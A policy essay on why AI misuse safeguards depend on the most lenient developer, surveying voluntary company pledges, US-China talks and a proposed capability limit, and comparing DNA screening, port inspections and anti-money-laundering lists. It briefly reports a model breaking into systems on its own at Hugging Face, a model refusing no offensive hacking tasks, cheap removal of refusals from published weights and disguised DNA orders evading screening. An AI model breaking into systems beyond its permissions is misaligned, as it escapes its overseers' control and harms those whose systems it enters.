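If each government can bind only the developers and hosts within its reach, the lowest standard of safeguards depends on the most lenient country. Since 2024, companies and governments have tried to deal with this by getting as many developers as possible to make the same promises. Other fields with the same problem have relied more on putting those who stay out of an agreement at a disadvantage.

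### What companies have promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists American, European, Middle Eastern and Asian signatories, including Zhipu.ai, the Chinese company now called Z.AI. The British government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* records that others had joined by February 2025. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate. Each company decides for itself which risks are too great, and the commitments set no minimum for refusals or filters.

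The Seoul summit commitments also give nobody the power to check whether companies keep them. In an earlier promise, made in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024.

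Z.AI is the most useful case for judging the Seoul commitments, because it signed them and publishes the weights of very capable models. The Future of Life Institute still listed no framework for it in November 2025, eighteen months after it signed. In 2026 Z.AI helped write a framework for open-weight models and released GLM-5.3 in stages, which is roughly what it had promised. Yet testers found that GLM-5.3 refused none of their offensive hacking tasks, so a developer can follow the agreed procedure and still lower the industry's minimum standard for refusals.

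DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not sign in Seoul, but DeepSeek and Alibaba joined a Chinese scheme. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the voluntary commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about their safety work. The commitments set no standard that a model has to meet. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025.

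Six American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The Chinese state broadcaster 央广网 gives the fullest account of the terms in *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026). Each company has to set up internal controls, a team to run them, an independent outside reviewer and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The companies also have to monitor what their models can do in hacking, biology and chemistry, and meet regularly to work out standards.

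The outside reviewer improves on Seoul. But as reported, the accord focuses more on stopping models from breaking into systems on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, than on what models do for criminals. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the controls as voluntary, and the text specifies no penalty. The White House was considering whether to give the controls legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

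| Agreement | Signatories | What it requires about misuse | Who checks | Permissive developers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including Z.AI | A published framework; no release if the company can't reduce the risk enough | Nobody with power to inspect | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | Safety teams and testing | Nobody outside with power to inspect | All non-Chinese developers |
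| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Monitoring of dangerous capabilities | A reviewer for each company | All Chinese developers |

Smaller groups cooperate more closely. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). All three keep their best models' weights private, so any common standard they reach would strengthen safeguards that are already among the strongest.

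### What governments have agreed

At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union also set out to define shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that China was not among them. Shared thresholds would have given everyone the same definition of a dangerous model. The countries aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but it ended without agreed thresholds. China signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

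The Seoul summit also led to an international network of government testing institutes. According to Open Philanthropy, its members committed to share information about capability evaluations. The American, British and Japanese institutes belong to it, but China has no member. The institutes can still test published Chinese models, since anyone can do so without the developer's permission. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights, but they had no authority to delay the release.

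Only the Chinese government can readily order DeepSeek or Moonshot AI to withhold a model, so talks between the U.S. and China could in principle do more to raise the lowest standard than any company pledge. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. After Xi's visit that month, they also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Such a channel can help the two governments avoid mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it doesn't require any developer to change a model.

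The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". The argument about the least restrictive developer implies that a shared minimum is needed, but neither government has said what it would contain. The accounts of the meeting don't mention refusals or published weights.

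The most specific reported result is an agreement between the leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent recalled it in comments to CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even if both sides keep to it, the agreement covers military uses of AI and doesn't affect whether a stranger can get help with a pathogen.

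On the same day, Trump told a meeting of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's position commits him to little while the terms are vague. Trump's opposition makes a global treaty unlikely for now, so a narrow deal between the two countries is more realistic.

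### A limit on capability

Some developers have proposed agreeing on how capable models may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

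OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, makes the case for comparing developers this way and publishes OpenAI's own scores. A model gives a probability to each token that could come next. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i).

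A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and developers usually measure it after the first stage of training, before they teach the model to answer questions or refuse them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's loss figures and offers to work on shared measures, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from the published figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss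 but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a limit on loss would have treated them the same. Such a limit would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Perplexity is also a weak yardstick for misuse. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they know about viruses, for instance because one developer filtered its training data, and perplexity doesn't measure safeguards at all. This limits how useful Altman and Brockman's proposal is against misuse, but it isn't a mistake in the proposal, because they are mainly worried about people losing control of AI.

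A limit on capability could still do something that refusals can't. In the earlier hypothetical market, A had a capability of 100 and an obstacle of 200 hours, B had a capability of 80, and C had a capability of 70 and an obstacle of 1 hour. Suppose A and B agree not to go beyond 100, but C doesn't join and gains 5 points a month. After four months C reaches 90, and the floor for the task that only A could do drops from 200 hours to 1. After six months C has caught up with A, and A's refusals no longer protect the public on any task that depends on capability alone.

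In the seventh month, C can do a task that needs a capability of 105. Without the pact, if A also gained 5 points a month, A could do it after one month, and for the next six months misusers could get help only by spending 200 hours getting past A's safeguards. The pact removes that risk, but it also removes the six months in which defenders could have used A's model to prepare. Under the pact, the ability comes first from C, the developer with the weakest safeguards.

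A pact among strict developers would therefore help most if C's progress depended on theirs. It probably does to some extent, through published research and distillation. If C slowed down along with A, the pact would delay the dangerous ability for everyone, but if C kept its pace, the pact would mainly change which developer reached it first.

OpenAI's *AI policy window* predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Anthropic has taken a small step on its own. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is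 Progressing Too Fast*. Neither the call for an international body nor Anthropic's waiting period puts any pressure on a developer that doesn't want to take part.

### Synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have nearly the same problem as AI developers. If one company declines to make part of a dangerous virus, the customer can try another. In 2009 several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and check customers' identities. The consortium has said that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The other 20 per cent matters more, because a customer whom the members refuse can try a supplier outside the consortium.

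The American government tried to use its own spending to get the remaining suppliers to screen their orders. Its 2024 *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that did so. Suppliers anywhere in the world would have to screen or lose those customers. But in May 2025, just as the rule was coming into force, an executive order required officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

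Screening itself worked badly in the best-known test. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the order. Customers hardly needed to look for a supplier that didn't screen, because simple disguises got past most of those that did. Esvelt helped found a group that offers its own screening system, so he had an interest in showing that existing ones were weak, but the deliveries are clear evidence regardless of that interest. The fragments were harmless as delivered, and assembling a virus from them takes considerable skill.

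*Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) reported a more encouraging result. The researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that they might still work but would look unfamiliar to screening software. Many of the redesigned sequences got through. After the researchers and the software's makers developed an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the sequences most likely to work. A few screening programs serve much of the industry, so one fix can protect many suppliers. Companies that host open-weight models could share filters in the same way.

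Screening still has two gaps. Most countries don't require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and a growing number of laboratories own benchtop machines that print DNA, so they don't need a supplier. As with a downloaded AI model, the manufacturer can build in a check, but the owner may be able to disable it.

Screening DNA orders could also stop some people who get instructions from a permissive AI model, since they may still need to order DNA. Suppose 95 per cent of disguised orders now succeed, about the share in the test. If better screening cut this to 10 per cent, about nine in ten people who placed such orders would fail at that point, however little the model refused.

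### Ships under lax flags

A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country, and some countries compete for registrations by inspecting very little. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities responded with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which now covers most of Europe's coast and Canada's. Inspectors board foreign ships in member ports and can detain a dangerous one until its owner repairs it. The authorities publish a ranking of countries by how often ships registered there are detained. Ships from poorly ranked countries get more inspections, and member ports can ban those that are detained repeatedly.

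Registering a ship in a country that hasn't joined the main shipping conventions doesn't help its owner, because the conventions require inspectors to treat such ships no more favourably than ships from member countries. None of the AI agreements has a comparable rule.

Port inspections seem to improve ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, studied Swedish inspection records and found that the number of faults fell by 63 per cent at the next inspection. That figure may overstate the improvement, since ships whose owners start avoiding Swedish ports don't get a second inspection there.

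The timing of a check also matters. *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compares two rules against oil pollution. One limited how much oily water a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and owners widely ignored it. The other required equipment that prevents such discharges. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the equipment, and nearly every tanker required to have it did. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule about a model's capabilities, checked before its developer publishes the weights, rather than a rule about how people use the model afterwards.

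Inspection raised standards for ships that trade with Europe, but ships that don't need strict ports can avoid it. A separate fleet of hundreds of old tankers now carries oil from countries under sanctions. These ships change flags often, transfer cargo at sea and deliver to buyers who don't ask questions.

### Countries weak on money laundering

Money launderers also look for the country with the weakest controls, because a bank there can pass their money on to banks in other countries. The leading industrial countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. It evaluates countries and publishes a "grey" list of those it is monitoring and a "black" list of those with the most serious failings. It can't fine anyone, but banks elsewhere put pressure on listed countries by treating payments to and from them as riskier and more expensive to handle.

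Researchers disagree about how much a listing costs a country, partly because they measure different things. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6 per cent of GDP. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad. Countries are often in economic trouble before they are listed, so some of the loss may have other causes.

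Governments respond to being listed by the Financial Action Task Force. The task force reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of the countries it assessed had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, finds that listed countries were quicker to criminalize the financing of terrorism, and attributes much of the effect to markets. Listed countries also have a reason to reform because doing so can get them off the list.

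However, laws don't always change conduct. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted to hide their identity. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The United States has never been on either list, even though the task force itself gave American rules on finding out who owns a company a failing grade in its 2016 evaluation.

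The study is a warning for AI in two ways. First, the most lenient supplier was often not in the country with the worst reputation, just as an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, was once better at hacking than DeepSeek's. Second, the lists work best on countries too small to ignore them, and China and the United States are large enough to do so.

### Why copied weights are harder to reach

In each of these fields, the party with low standards keeps needing something from parties with higher ones.

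| Field | What the lenient party needs | When the check happens | Measured effect | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | Customers with public funding | At every order | Weak against disguised orders in 2023–24; better after software updates | Suppliers that don't screen; owners of benchtop machines |
| Shipping | Access to ports | At every inspected visit | 63 per cent fewer faults at the next inspection | Tankers that avoid strict ports |
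| Money laundering | Foreign banks | At every payment | Better laws in most countries; modest change in practice | Powerful countries; firms that ignore their own laws |
| Open-weight AI | Chips, customers and hosts, until release | Only before release | None yet | Anyone with a copy |

The comparison with shipping fails for a misuser who has downloaded a model, because a ship has to keep returning to port, while the misuser can keep using the model without dealing with its developer or anyone else. The comparison holds much better for the developer, who wants to train another model and needs chips, money, staff and customers to do it. Outside pressure can therefore affect the developer's next release, but not a model that is already out.

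Controls on chips are the earliest point at which an agreement could restrict a model, since every capable model has to be trained on a large cluster of chips before anyone can publish it. But the cluster need not be enormous. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to running its 2,048 Nvidia chips for 57 days. Removing a published model's refusals takes so little computing power that no control on chips would prevent it.

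The United States already limits the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and it tightened those limits just before the Shenzhen summit. The limits apply regardless of what a developer does about safety. If Moonshot AI trained its next model to withstand every known jailbreak, it would get no more chips. Countries on the money-laundering lists have a way to get off them, and chip controls could similarly offer more computing power to developers that let outsiders test their models before release. American officials might refuse because they also want to slow China's AI industry for military reasons, and Chinese officials might not want their companies to depend on the offer.

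Restricting **market access** can deter developers from releasing unsafe models if they expect to lose customers as a result. Suppose a developer earns $40 million a year in countries that would exclude it for publishing an unsafe model, and stricter safeguards would cost it $15 million. It has a financial reason to comply if it thinks the chance of exclusion is above 37.5 per cent. If it earns only $10 million there, even certain exclusion would cost it less than the safeguards. Developers that give their models away may earn little from most of their users, which makes this pressure weaker than for a shipping company.

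**Cloud hosting** matters mostly after a model's release. If the large cloud companies of several countries agreed to put the same tested filter on every open-weight model they run, users couldn't avoid it by switching between them. Like port inspection, the agreement wouldn't cover anyone outside it, but it would still be useful against misuse by people with little skill or money.

**A shared interest in preventing catastrophe** can lead governments to restrict AI models without outside pressure. This interest is strongest for pathogens, because an engineered disease released in one country could kill people in every country. The Chinese government therefore has its own reasons to prevent the publication of a model that can help a novice make one. The shared interest is weaker for hacking, since the US and Chinese governments both hack and may expect to gain more from the tools than they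 lose. This suggests starting with a narrow agreement that no developer in either country will publish the weights of a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons.

Such an agreement would be unusually easy to check, because testers in other countries could examine a model the day a company published it, whereas countries can hide missiles. But by then nobody could withdraw the model, so both governments would have to test models before release or make the penalty for a breach so severe that no company would risk it.

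Governments would also have to agree on what counts as substantial help and who measures it. Researchers have begun to measure such help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models. But governments have no shared threshold for how much help is too much. Without one, the United States and China could sign the same agreement on biological weapons and still reach opposite decisions about the same model.
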